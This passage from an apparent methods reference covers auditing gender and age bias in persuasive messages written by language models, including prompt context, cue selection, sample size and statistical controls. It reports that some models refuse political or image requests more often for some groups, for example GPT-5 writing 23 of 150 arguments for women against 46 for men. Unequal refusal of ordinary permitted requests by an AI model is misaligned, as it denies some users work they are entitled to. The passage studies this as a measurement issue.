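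The result may not hold for the next model either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that persuasiveness differed among seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) notes that researchers cannot easily repeat such large trials for every release. As a proxy, it proposes testing how well a model predicts whether someone with given demographics would find an argument convincing. That may indicate how well the model could target people, but it is risky as a fairness test because a model that has learned the stereotype that women respond to warmth would predict that warm messages persuade them, whether or not they do.

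### Messages that demean without persuading

Suppose a message tells older women to have a clever grandson explain their electricity bill to them. If every reader dismisses it and keeps her opinion, the measured effect is zero. If the men's version also fails, the disparity between the two groups is zero as well. Critics of the effect-based view say the message still wrongs these women because of what it implies about them. By the same reasoning, trying to frighten someone into buying something is wrong even if she doesn't buy it.

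Supporters can reply that a tester can also measure effects other than attitude change, such as feeling insulted, trusting the sender less and expecting less of oneself. In Velez and colleagues' study, hidden persuasion hardly changed opinions, but it made people rate the chatbot as 0.12 standard deviations more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. A tester who asked older women whether a message talked down to them would probably catch the line about the grandson.

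The reply doesn't cover a reader who fails to notice that a message is patronising, perhaps because people have patronised her for years. If only the message's effect on her matters, it does her no wrong, which is hard to accept. A more defensible version of the view uses measured effects to decide whether persuasion is unequal, and judges demeaning content by a separate rule that applies whether or not anyone was persuaded.

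## Bare prompts or prompts with context

On any of the four views, a tester has to generate messages before comparing them, and the result can depend on how much the prompt contains. Islam used both standalone prompts, which gave only the task, the stance and the demographic cue, and context-rich ones. Every prompt opened with the same short definitions of pro-energy (support for oil, gas, coal and fracking) and clean energy. The instruction that followed had three parts, with slots in square brackets:

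| Part | Standalone | Context-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Generate a message in 50 words | Generate a [Theme] themed message in 50 words |
| Audience | encouraging [Age], [Gender] | encouraging [Age], [Gender] from the [Region] of US |
| Goal | to adopt [Stance] | to adopt [Stance] |

Gendered wording appeared with both kinds of prompt. Given a bare prompt, Mistral ended a clean-energy message for young women with the hashtag "#CleanEnergyQueen". When the prompt also specified a patriotic theme and a region, it addressed men aged 25 to 44 as "Southwest brothers".

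Standalone prompts isolate the effect of the demographic label. If two prompts differ only in "Female" and "Male", only that word and chance can explain a difference between the outputs. But few campaigns would use such a bare prompt, and a model may write differently when it is given more information. Adding context also brings in other influences on the output. As Tonneau and colleagues write, "greater realism entails greater dimensional complexity".

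In Islam's word lists, for example, the adjectives most typical of Llama's messages to men include "midwest" and "southeast", while those most typical of its messages to women include "northeastern" and "southern". Each region appeared equally often for both genders. The words probably reflect how Llama fitted place names into its sentences, so they are weak evidence of gender stereotyping.

### What a bare prompt leaves open

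A test with a bare prompt shows that the demographic label changed the text, but not how. If the prompt doesn't name a theme, the model has to choose one, and it may choose different themes for women and men.

A hypothetical model writes only about jobs or family. Its messages about jobs score 0.5 for forcefulness and its messages about family score 0.1, whoever they address. With a bare prompt, it writes about jobs in 70% of messages to men and 40% of messages to women. Its average forcefulness is 0.38 for men and 0.26 for women, a gap of 0.12. When the prompt names the theme, the gap disappears, because the model is equally forceful with both genders on each theme.

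Adding context can therefore shrink a disparity as well as widen it. In the imagined case, both results are correct. Women get less forceful messages with the bare prompt, where the model chooses the theme, but not with the themed prompt, where the campaign chooses it.

### The claim that context amplifies bias

Islam concludes that contextual prompts systematically amplify the disparities. The audit can't support this, because it never applied the same measure to both settings. It scored the standalone messages only for categories of words, such as agentic or communal ones. It scored the context-rich messages for formality, emotion and persuasion, and its word analysis of them listed individual nouns and adjectives instead of comparing the categories again. Both halves report odds ratios, but a ratio for all agentic words can't be directly compared with a ratio for a single word such as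 "trailblazer".

With only 16 standalone messages per model, it was sensible not to analyze style and persuasion in that half, but this leaves no baseline for persuasion. The gaps in certainty found with context might be larger than, smaller than, or the same as those without it.

The difference in sample size could also make context appear to amplify the gap. Suppose the true gap in certainty is 0.3 standard deviations in both settings. A test would find it significant less than one time in ten with eight messages per gender, but almost nine times in ten with the 220 per gender in the context-rich setting. A reader who saw a significant gap only in the context-rich setting might conclude that context had caused it.

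### How to measure amplification

Amplification is the growth of a disparity when context is added:

gap = mean score for men − mean score for women

amplification = gap with context − gap without context

Both gaps must come from the same model and the same measure, with equal numbers of messages. The tester should keep the sign of each gap so that chance differences can cancel out. Reporting both gaps next to the amplification also helps, since a gap that goes from 0.10 to −0.10 has reversed direction without changing size.

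Standardised effect sizes can mislead here because themes make messages more varied, which increases the standard deviation. If the gap between women and men stays at 0.12 while the standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the effect size falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Reporting the raw gap, or dividing the gap by the same standard deviation in both settings, avoids this.

A tester can add theme and region one at a time to find out which part of the context matters. Another version of the prompt adds an irrelevant sentence to check whether any extra text has the same effect. For clean energy, Islam's grid has six themes, five regions and four age groups, which makes 120 combinations per gender. At five messages per combination, that is 600 messages per gender. The other versions can reach the same total with more repeats, such as 150 messages per age group for the bare prompt.

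The table shows invented results for certainty, on Islam's scale from −1 to 1.

| Prompt | Women | Men | Gap | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 | – |
| With an irrelevant sentence | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| With region | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| With theme | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| With theme and region | −0.27 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Islam's published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.4, which gives each gap a standard error of 0.023. Amplification is the difference between two gaps, so its standard error is 0.033. The amplification of 0.09 from theme and region together is 2.8 standard errors, which is good evidence that context widened the gap. The 0.06 from theme alone falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.01 from region is indistinguishable from zero. This calculation treats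 all messages as independent, although messages on the same theme probably resemble one another.

If the bare setting had only eight messages per gender, as in Islam's audit, the standard error of the amplification would be at least 0.2, so context would have to widen the gap by about 0.4 for the increase to be detectable.

The tester should also look at each theme separately. An average gap of 0.14 could come from gaps of 0.04 in five themes and 0.64 in messages about future generations. Context would then amplify bias in only one theme and reduce it slightly in the rest, so it would be wrong to say that context amplifies bias in general.

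### Exam questions and salary advice

Changing the task can matter more than adding detail to it. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave models three tasks while varying a stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status. In the first, they gave four models a persona, such as "You are a female", and had them answer multiple-choice exam questions in 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, 5 were significant, far fewer than chance alone could have produced, and 2 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

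In the second task, the persona belonged to the user, and the models judged whether the user's answer was correct. This task produced more significant differences between women and men, and in all of them the models accepted women's answers more often. They did so even when the answers were wrong.

The third task was to advise a person on what salary to ask for in a job interview. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Women were often advised to ask for less than men. When the attributes that had drawn the highest and lowest figures were combined, a "Male Asian expatriate" was advised to ask for significantly more than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

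A developer who ran only the exam test would have concluded that the models were nearly free of bias. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task either, because the tests differed in other ways. The persona described the model in the first task and the user in the third. An exam answer can only be right or wrong, while a salary can shift by a few thousand dollars. The researchers also generated 30 salaries per prompt but only one exam answer.

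Even for salary advice, results differ between studies. When Kearney and colleagues placed real conversations before salary questions, without stating the user's gender, the models recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The two studies used different models, so the change of cue may not fully explain the difference. Neither result on its own justifies a general claim about which gender gets better advice.

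### Unequal power and personality

Tan and Lee (2025) come closer to a like-for-like test in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, because they used the same measures and equal numbers of scenarios in both settings. They had GPT-4o write 100 social situations in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. In half of them, one person had power over the other, as when a supervisor decides whether an employee's project can go ahead. Five small models then wrote a reply from one character to the other, with and without stated identities such as race, age or religion.

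A judge model compared each reply with the version that had no stated identities. For each pair of identities, Tan and Lee calculated how often the judge preferred the reply with identities, and then how much this win rate varied between pairs. The variation was larger in the unequal situations for all five models, by 9.5% to 55.5%. They also measured how much the meaning of each reply differed from the version without identities. In the unequal situations, this difference varied more between pairs for four models and 8.8% less for the fifth.

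This suggests that unequal power widens disparities, but the unequal situations were different stories, so something other than power may have caused the increase. Some of the variation must also be due to chance. In the equal situations, win rates varied between identities by 0.05 to 0.08. If single verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.35 (an assumed figure), averages over 50 situations could differ by about 0.05 without any bias. A better test would use one story in two versions, with and without the power difference, and compare both with a same-cue baseline.

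Personality is another kind of context. For *The Persona Effect*, a 2026 master's thesis, Kumar and Gautam used six models to generate 23,400 stories in English and Hindi, varying the character's gender, occupation and personality. Making the character manipulative or callous moved the language towards male stereotypes, while making the character agreeable or honest moved it away. In many conditions, personality changed the language more than the gender label did.

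Kumar and Gautam call this amplification, but a callous personality may make stories about women and men more masculine by the same amount, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. The finding still matters for campaigns, because a prompt that asks for a tough or caring tone could change the messages more than the audience label does. A tester who lets the requested tone differ between groups would mistake the effect of tone for the effect of gender.

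### When context removes a stereotype

Adding one uninformative sentence to a prompt can hide a bias. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models fill a gap with "he" or "she" in sentences such as one about a mechanic who had completed a repair for a customer. When the prompt contained only that sentence, the models' choices correlated with common gender stereotypes about the role.

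The researchers then put another sentence in front that referred to the customer as "he" or "she". Although this gives no information about the mechanic's gender, the correlation with stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. An audit that measured only stereotypes would have recorded an improvement, even though the models were no fairer because they were now guessing from a different irrelevant detail.

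By contrast, *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025) reports that adding scenarios to the questions in a bias test made eight models answer decisively more often, in 49% to 61% of responses. Decisive answers give a model more chances to express a stereotype, but they don't in themselves show a gap between groups. Together, these experiments give no reason to expect context to push bias in one direction.

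### Prompts based on real requests

If context can change a result in either direction, a bare test must at least rank models correctly to be useful for predicting real behaviour. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked this for stereotypes about gender and occupation. They compared bare tests, such as predicting the next word after "accountant is", with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of typical product users, and exercises for people learning English.

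Both kinds of test measured how much more often the model chose men than women, the size of that imbalance regardless of direction, and how closely the choices followed stereotypes about each occupation. Among three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on every bare test. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random.

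Results also varied among the realistic tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories didn't necessarily do well on language exercises. Replacing one general-purpose test with another is therefore risky. Results on bedtime stories may be a poor guide to results on campaign texts, even though both tasks are more realistic than finishing a sentence. Lum and colleagues tested models that are now old, but their reason for testing the intended use directly doesn't depend on the models' age. They also acknowledge that they wrote the prompts themselves rather than sampling them from real users.

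Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) show in *IssueBench* how to use real requests in a controlled comparison. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations and kept the requests for help with writing about political issues. Four annotators replaced the issue in each request with a placeholder and removed words that favoured one side. They left everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes, so one template reads "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

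This produced 3,916 templates. Combining them with 212 issues, each in a neutral, positive and negative version, gave about 2.49 million prompts. Every issue appears in every template, so a difference between issues can't come from one of them having more formal or more carelessly written requests.

IssueBench measures which side a model takes, not how it treats different groups, but its method would also work for audiences. A tester could collect real requests for targeted messages, replace the audience in each with a placeholder, and fill the placeholder with every group in turn. Some requests would need more editing because they contain several clues about the audience. For example, changing only "women" to "men" in a request for a message to "retired women who miss their grandchildren" leaves the other clues in place.

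### Conversation histories

A chatbot's richest context is what the user has already told it. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) put about 34,500 real conversations before questions on salaries, medicine, law, politics and benefits, then compared the answers across user groups. They tested three models, including the 2026 model Qwen3.6 27B.

Differences between groups were often statistically significant but small. For salaries, significant gaps between the two most different groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the most different groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 questions. However, recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

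Earlier, Kearney and colleagues found that answers differed significantly between women and men, and between Black and White users, on more than half the questions in some subjects. But they mostly measured shifts in the probability of "yes" or "no", and a shift can be significant without changing the answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the actual answers, which is closer to what the user sees.

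The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers much better than the user's demographics did. For example, salary advice depended more on whether someone had been discussing a job search or travel than on their age or gender. The models also seemed unable to infer most of the users' demographics. When a larger model, Kimi K2.6, guessed seven attributes from the conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency.

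Tonneau and colleagues also found that conversations contain much more information than the user's identity. Their models identified Black users from a past conversation in fewer than 2% of cases, but the text's reading difficulty predicted the answer in all nine combinations of task and model. If older women talk to a chatbot about health more often than young men do, they may later get different answers even if the model hasn't guessed their age or gender.

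This matters to someone who judges fairness by outcomes, because one group gets different answers. But it doesn't break the equal-treatment rule for matched audiences, since the inputs differ in more than the cue. A tester can make the inputs more similar by comparing conversations that began with the same opening message, as Tonneau and colleagues did with one of their two datasets, although the conversations may still diverge.

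Longer histories don't necessarily bias a model more. *AMEL* (2026) studied how earlier messages sway a model's later judgements and found that the bias was as large after 5 turns as after 50. The study did not involve demographic groups, so it's only weak evidence that testers may be able to use short histories.

### Stored profiles

A stored profile makes the cue easier to isolate, because a tester can change one line and keep the user's other details the same. *The Personalization Trap* found that demographic biases also appeared when models with such a profile gave emotional advice. It recommends that before developers add stored memories to prompts, they check for gaps between groups on tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter.

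Measuring the effect of gender takes at least three versions of the prompt: one with no profile, one with a profile that says the user is a woman, and one with an otherwise identical profile that says the user is a man. The difference between the outputs of the last two shows the effect of the stated gender. Comparing only prompts with and without a profile can't isolate this effect, because adding any profile may change the text. Repeating the test with short and long profiles would show whether the other details in a profile amplify the effect of gender.

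Memory can also carry a bias from one task into the next. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) provides 3,776 decision tasks, such as estimating salaries for people of different genders, across nine areas. A test that starts each prompt with an empty memory can't detect bias that builds up across tasks. None of these studies of histories and memory scored persuasive messages, so we don't know whether a long profile makes a campaign text more or less forceful towards one group.

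### Which prompt for which question

| Question | Prompts to use |
|---|---|
| Does the audience label alone change the text? | Standalone prompts, with many repeats |
| Does a theme or region widen the gap? | The same prompts with and without that detail, scored in the same way |
| How unequal are the messages a campaign will send? | The campaign's own prompts, changing only the audience |
| Do a chatbot's users get different answers in practice? | Real conversation histories from each group |
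| Does a stored attribute cause the difference? | One stored profile, changing only that attribute |

A campaign that can run only one test should use its own prompts, because a test with bare prompts may not predict what the campaign's prompts produce. If the results are unequal, bare prompts can then help show whether the group label alone is enough to cause the difference. A developer whose model will serve thousands of campaigns can't test every prompt and needs a broad sample of real requests instead.

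## Separating the demographic cue from topic, stance, wording and chance

Even with realistic prompts, a gap between groups can have several causes. If messages for women are gentler than messages for men, the word "Female" in the prompt may be responsible. But the women's messages may also have covered gentler topics, or the gap may come from one phrasing of the request. The model may also have refused the requests that would have produced its most forceful messages to women. A tester has to plan for most of these possibilities before generating any text.

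### Crossing each group with each topic and stance

An invented grid for testing campaign messages might look like this:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in the prompt | Women, men, not stated | 3 |
| Age group | 25–44, 65+ | 2 |
| Stance | For clean energy, for fossil fuels | 2 |
| Theme | Economy, health | 2 |
| Phrasing | Three wordings of the same request | 3 |

The first four factors give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and writing each one in three phrasings gives 72 prompts. With five messages per prompt, the test has 360 messages, or 120 for each gender version. Every theme appears equally often with every audience, so themes alone can't create a gap.

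Each theme also needs to be paired with both stances. In Islam's grid, the economy is the only theme that appears under both. For example, patriotism appears only in messages supporting fossil fuels, and human health only in messages supporting clean energy. Comparisons between women and men are unaffected, because both get every theme. But if the messages supporting fossil fuels were more forceful, the audit could not separate the effect of the stance from that of patriotic themes. Pauli and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting an argument for and an argument against each political proposal.

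A model that helps to write the test material can undo the crossing. For example, it may make most of the engineers men when it invents the audience profiles. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) prevents this by drawing each attribute at random from fixed probabilities before a model turns the list into a description. However, the tool also uses a model to discard profiles with contradictory or highly improbable combinations, which could bring stereotypes back in if the model rejects a 70-year-old female engineer as improbable.

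### Which group moved

A gap between two groups doesn't show which group's label caused it, and a developer needs to know that to fix the gap. In Islam's audit, GPT-4o's certainty score averaged −0.19 for women and −0.06 for men. If messages with no stated gender had averaged −0.07, the label "Female" would have made GPT-4o hedge more, while "Male" would have had little effect. If they had averaged −0.18, the gap would have come mostly from "Male" making GPT-4o more certain.

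The version without a cue may not be a neutral reference point. Tonneau and colleagues had three models predict users' race from prompts that contained no sign of it. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B predicted White for nearly all users, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". For the first two models, adding the label "White" may change little because they already default to a White user.

Removing the label also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the generated text. A tester can check for this by using an uninformative label instead, such as "adults".

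### Phrasings, names and other cues

If a test uses only one wording, a quirk of that wording can look like an effect of gender. Weeber and colleagues therefore put each label or name into five sentence templates. They also used five names per group, each chosen because at least 90% of the registered voters in North Carolina with that name belonged to the group.

Using several names matters because results can depend on which names a tester picks (*ImplicitBBQ*, 2026). A test with one name per group has no protection against this, but long lists largely solve the problem. Tonneau and colleagues compared three lists of 200 names with little overlap, and the changes they produced in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99.

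Testing more names doesn't make up for using only one type of cue. For each combination of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues took the direction of bias that most cues agreed on as the reference. A single cue showed the opposite direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority direction isn't necessarily right, but a tester who relied on one cue would often have reached a different conclusion from one who used several.

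Models often fail to infer a user's group from indirect cues. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases from an explicit label, but in only 9.7% from dialect and 9% to 36% from first names, depending on the list of names. If a test with names finds no gap, the model may treat the groups equally, or it may not have connected the names with any group. Asking the model separately to guess the group helps distinguish these explanations, but it doesn't settle the question, because dialect changed OLMo2-7B's answers even though the model never guessed that the user was Black.

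Explicit labels can also make a model behave unusually. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), replacing labels with names lowered most models' net bias (the share of decisions in favour of a group minus the share against it). The models may have favoured some groups because the label made the issue obvious.

Researchers have also tried other cues. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares descriptions such as "a Hispanic woman" with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". *ImplicitBBQ* uses characteristics such as having wrinkles. In a campaign prompt, the equivalent might be "grandmothers" instead of "women over 65". But "grandmothers" also brings up family, so the matching prompt should be for "grandfathers", not "men over 65". The tester should report each cue's result separately, because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

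A test that changes the demographic cue must keep the request the same. When Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to translate their questions into African American English, a native speaker checked all 546 translated parts and corrected two. They then used an automated comparison to confirm that every number, such as how long a symptom had lasted, was unchanged.

### Off-stance messages and refusals

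A model told to argue for clean energy may instead write a balanced list of pros and cons. If it does this more often when writing for women, the messages for women will seem less forceful because fewer of them try to persuade. A judge model that doesn't know the audience can check whether each text takes the requested side. Weeber and colleagues did something similar, using Llama 3.3 70B to score the stance of political texts on a five-point scale. The tester should report how often each group's messages fail to take the requested side, and the gap in forcefulness between groups among the messages that do.

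Refusals can distort the comparison even more. GPT-5 refused so often that Pauli and colleagues obtained only 23 of 150 political arguments for women and 46 of 150 for men. This left at most 23 matched pairs, on the issues GPT-5 was least likely to refuse.

Excluding refusals from the scores can create a gap between groups. In an invented example, a model writes arguments on 100 issues for men. Fifty score 0.8 for forcefulness and the rest score 0.2. Its arguments for women would be equally forceful, but it refuses to write 30 of the 50 that would score 0.8. With refusals excluded, the average score is 0.5 for men and about 0.37 for women.

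| How the tester handles refusals | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all completed texts | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Keeps only issues with a text for both | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Scores each refusal as 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The first method is misleading because it makes unequal refusals look like a difference in writing style. The second correctly shows that the model writes the same way for both groups, but it does not show that 30 messages are missing. The third measures how much persuasion each group would receive if the campaign sent whatever the model wrote. A clear report gives the second method's result together with the refusal rates, 30% and 0%.

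Dropping refused requests can also change which topics a test covers. Pauli and colleagues list nine of the ten requests they removed, and five of those are about gender quotas, same-sex marriage, non-binary people or gender-neutral bathrooms. Messages for women and men might differ more on these issues than on others, although removing ten requests out of 150 probably didn't change the averages much.

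Refusal rates often differ between groups in other settings too. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images of people. Qwen2-VL refused in 50.8% of cases for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, while four of the other models refused in at most 2.2% of cases for any group. These rates include blank answers and generic disclaimers as well as explicit refusals.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts partial refusals separately. It uses a chi-square test to compare the number of each type of response with the number expected if all groups had the same rates. Refusals were often more frequent for marginalised groups, such as transgender women and men, than for groups such as men in general.

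### How many messages a comparison needs

Islam's results for GPT-4o make it possible to estimate how large a text audit should be. The calculations here and in the next part are this reference's own, not Islam's. The average PBI was 0.334 for women and 0.562 for men, a gap of 0.228, with a t-statistic of 3.15 and 220 messages per gender. If both genders' scores have the same standard deviation (SD), then

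t = gap / (SD × √(2/n))

SD = (0.228 / 3.15) × √(220/2) ≈ 0.76.

The gap is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations. As in tests on readers, an 80% chance of detecting it requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.76 / 0.228)² ≈ 175 messages per gender.

The same formula shows the smallest gap that each part of the audit could reliably detect:

| Part of the audit | Messages per gender | Smallest gap in SDs | In PBI points |
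|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone prompts | 8 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| One theme under one stance | 20 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| One age group | 55 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| All context-rich prompts | 220 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With eight messages per gender, the gap would have to be more than four times as large as the one Islam found. An exact calculation for such a small sample gives a slightly higher threshold of about 1.5 standard deviations.

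Significant gaps found in small samples also tend to be exaggerated. Islam's emotion tests covered one theme at a time, so each model had 20 messages per gender. At that size, only an observed gap of about 0.64 standard deviations or more is significant. If the true gap is smaller, the result is significant only when chance inflates the observed gap, so Llama's large gap in caring scores may be an overestimate.

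The invented grid above has 24 prompts per gender version, so it would need eight messages per prompt to pass 175. But two messages from each of 96 prompts would better indicate what a campaign's next prompt will produce than eight from each of 24. The tester should add prompts before repeats, as long as each prompt produces at least two messages for the same group.

### The same-cue baseline

Two messages for the same group can differ a lot by chance. If PBI scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.76, two randomly chosen messages for women differ on average by

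2 × 0.76 / √π ≈ 0.86.

With GPT-4o's full gender gap of 0.228, a randomly chosen message for a woman and one for a man would differ by 0.88 on average, ignoring the direction of the difference. This average would be almost the same without the gap.

This makes one published figure hard to interpret. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) reports a gender gap of 0.83 in PBI for climate messages from Qwen2.5-7B, before any attempt to reduce it. The paper describes the measure as "pairwise persuasion-bias gaps" across matched pairs but gives no formula. The figure is probably the average absolute difference within pairs, because a difference of 0.83 between the average scores for women and men would be almost four times GPT-4o's gap. The age gap is also nearly identical, at 0.84, which is consistent with ordinary variation between messages producing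 most of both gaps.

The study generated only one message for each combination of audience and context, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output vary. It therefore has no same-cue baseline, and the 0.83 could be mostly bias or mostly chance.

GPT-4o's 0.86 cannot serve as the missing baseline either. Qwen's messages were longer, and their scores may vary by a different amount. GPT-4o's standard deviation also includes differences between themes and regions, whereas the two messages in a matched pair have the same theme and region. If those differences made up half the variance, two GPT-4o messages from the same prompt would differ by only about 0.61, and an average gap of 0.83 would be well above chance. Testing this requires at least two messages for each audience from each prompt.

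Randomly swapping the gender labels within pairs can test whether chance explains Pauli and colleagues' overall gender gap, which averages the signed differences in each category and then takes the absolute value. A tester can repeat the swapping a thousand times and recalculate the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test doesn't work for the absolute difference within a pair, which stays the same whichever message is labelled "Female".

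### FairPair

*FairPair* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) builds the baseline into its measure. A model continues a prompt such as "John is a man working as a doctor" many times, and does the same with a matching prompt about Jane. Another model then rewrites the John texts to be about Jane, changing only the name and gendered words.

Every text is now about Jane, so a scoring tool can't give one a better score just because it contains a different name or group. The researchers show why this matters with an insulting sentence about a white man. When they changed only "white" to "black", a standard classifier rated the sentence 43% more likely to be an insult.

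FairPair calculates three averages:

- B, the difference between a rewritten John text and an original Jane text
- V₁, the difference between two rewritten John texts
- V₂, the difference between two original Jane texts

The result is

F = B² / (V₁ × V₂).

If the name makes no difference, F is about 1. The difference can be measured in sentiment or in vocabulary, where 0 means that two texts use the same words and 1 means that they share none. InstructGPT had a B of 0.81 for vocabulary, but two texts that began with the same name differed by about as much, 0.79 for John and 0.81 for Jane. F was therefore only 1.04, although B alone would suggest a large bias.

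Across six models, from GPT-2 to InstructGPT, F ranged from 1.00 to 1.09. The differences were statistically significant for every model except GPT-2, the smallest. In texts from the two most capable models, words about professional ability and finance were more common after John's name, and words about family, hobbies and kindness were more common after Jane's. These models are now very old, so the method is more useful today than the results.

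An F close to 1 can still reflect a meaningful gap. If scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4o's gap of 0.228 in PBI would give an F of only about 1.05. F can also exceed 1 when the averages are equal but one group's texts vary more. InstructGPT's sentiment scores varied more for Jane than for John. If those scores followed a bell curve, that difference in variation alone would give an F of 1.03, compared with the 1.09 observed. F doesn't show the direction of a difference, so a tester should also report the signed gap.

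FairPair would be relatively easy to apply to campaign messages that address the reader as "you", because they contain few gendered words to replace, although "dude" and "lady" in Llama's messages would need rewriting. The tester would also have to decide whether to neutralise "grandkids" and "fishing trips" or treat them as part of the content being compared, as FairPair's method implies.

A baseline is also useful for group averages. Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on a sample of their questions. For each cue, the average recommended salary had a standard deviation of at most $676 across runs. The averages for different cues ranged from $81,700 to $93,600, a far wider range than chance could explain.

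### Combinations of attributes

A model could be more forceful towards older men than older women, but more forceful towards younger women than younger men. The two gaps could cancel out in an overall comparison of women and men. Islam reports gender and age results separately and does not analyse combinations of the two.

The audit was also too small to test reliably whether the gender gap depends on age. That test subtracts the gap in one age group from the gap in another, and each gap would be based on 55 messages per gender. With GPT-4o's standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 0.21. The audit could therefore reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.57, which is two and a half times the overall gender gap.

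The number of combinations also grows quickly as attributes are added. Weeber and colleagues tested ten groups, each defined by a single attribute. Crossing their three gender categories, four ethnic groups and three age bands would have produced 36 groups. Testers with a limited budget can choose a few combinations in advance, such as older women, and generate enough messages for those.

### Correcting for many comparisons

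Two genders and four age groups make eight audiences and 28 possible pairs. Comparing every pair on four measures in three models takes 336 tests. If the audience had no effect, about 17 of them would still be significant at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Only four of Islam's twelve gender tests on the PBI and its parts remained significant after it. The same four remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Two of the four, GPT-4o's gaps in certainty and PBI, are not independent findings, because certainty is part of the PBI.

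Correcting for multiple tests increases the sample a tester needs. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, detecting GPT-4o's gap would take about 305 messages per gender instead of 175. A tester can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison before generating any text and treating the rest as exploratory.

The direction of the results matters as well as how many are significant. Pauli and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of their difference and checks whether the larger differences tend to favour one gender. For personal messages, 19 categories and 13 models make 247 tests, so about 12 would be significant by chance. But chance would not explain why many models are warmer to women and more direct to men.

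### Combining the controls in a regression

A regression can estimate the effect of each label while accounting for the prompt. For the invented grid, it would be

score = prompt effect + w × woman + m × man + chance.

"Woman" is 1 if the prompt is for women and 0 otherwise, and "man" is defined the same way. The prompt effect is the expected score when the prompt states no gender, with a separate value for each of the 24 combinations of age, stance, theme and phrasing. In the earlier example, where messages with no stated gender had an average certainty of −0.07, w is −0.12 and m is 0.01. The gap, m − w, is 0.13, and almost all of it comes from the label "Female". To test whether age changes the gap, the tester adds terms for older women and older men.

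In a complete grid, prompt effects don't change the estimated gap, but they usually make it more precise by removing variation between prompts. They matter more when refusals leave parts of the grid empty. In the refusal example, a regression with an effect for each issue would correctly give a gap of 0 in how the model writes, instead of 0.13. The tester would still have to report the refusals separately.

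Adjusting for something that the label itself changes is a mistake. If a model mentions grandchildren more often to women and hedges more when it does, adjusting for grandchildren removes part of the gap that the tester wants to measure. Once the gap has been measured, such adjustments can help explain it. When Tonneau and colleagues included both the user's race signalled by the cue and the race GPT-5.2 guessed, only the guess predicted salary advice. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it took to be Black than to those it took to be White.

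The right standard error also depends on whether the claim covers only the phrasings tested or other phrasings too. Suppose the gap is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24 with three different phrasings. The average is 0.13, and with enough repeats it would be highly significant for those three. To generalise to other phrasings, the tester has to treat the three gaps as a sample of three. The standard error is then 0.057 and t is 2.3, well below the 4.3 needed for significance with so few phrasings.

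## Whether the text measures capture persuasive pressure

A complete grid with enough repeats can show that the label "Female" lowered a score, but not that a lower score means less pressure on the reader, which depends on what the score counts. Islam's audit is a good test case because it used five kinds of measure and published its formulas, word lists and a set of scored messages.

### Word categories, embeddings and classifiers

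The simplest measure sorts words into categories, such as agentic or communal, and uses an odds ratio to compare how often each category appears in messages to women and men. Unlike the odds ratio for single words, it compares a category only with the other listed words, not with the whole text. Suppose messages to men contain 30 agentic words and 60 communal ones, and messages to women contain 15 and 60. The odds ratio for agentic words is (30/60)/(15/60) = 2. For communal words it is (60/30)/(60/15) = 0.5, even though both groups received 60. A low ratio for one category may only reflect a high ratio for another.

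The categories also overlap. "Force" and words beginning with "assert" or "confiden" count as both masculine and agentic, and "lead" counts as both a masculine word and a leadership word. If messages to men score higher in all three categories, the cause could be a few words counted more than once.

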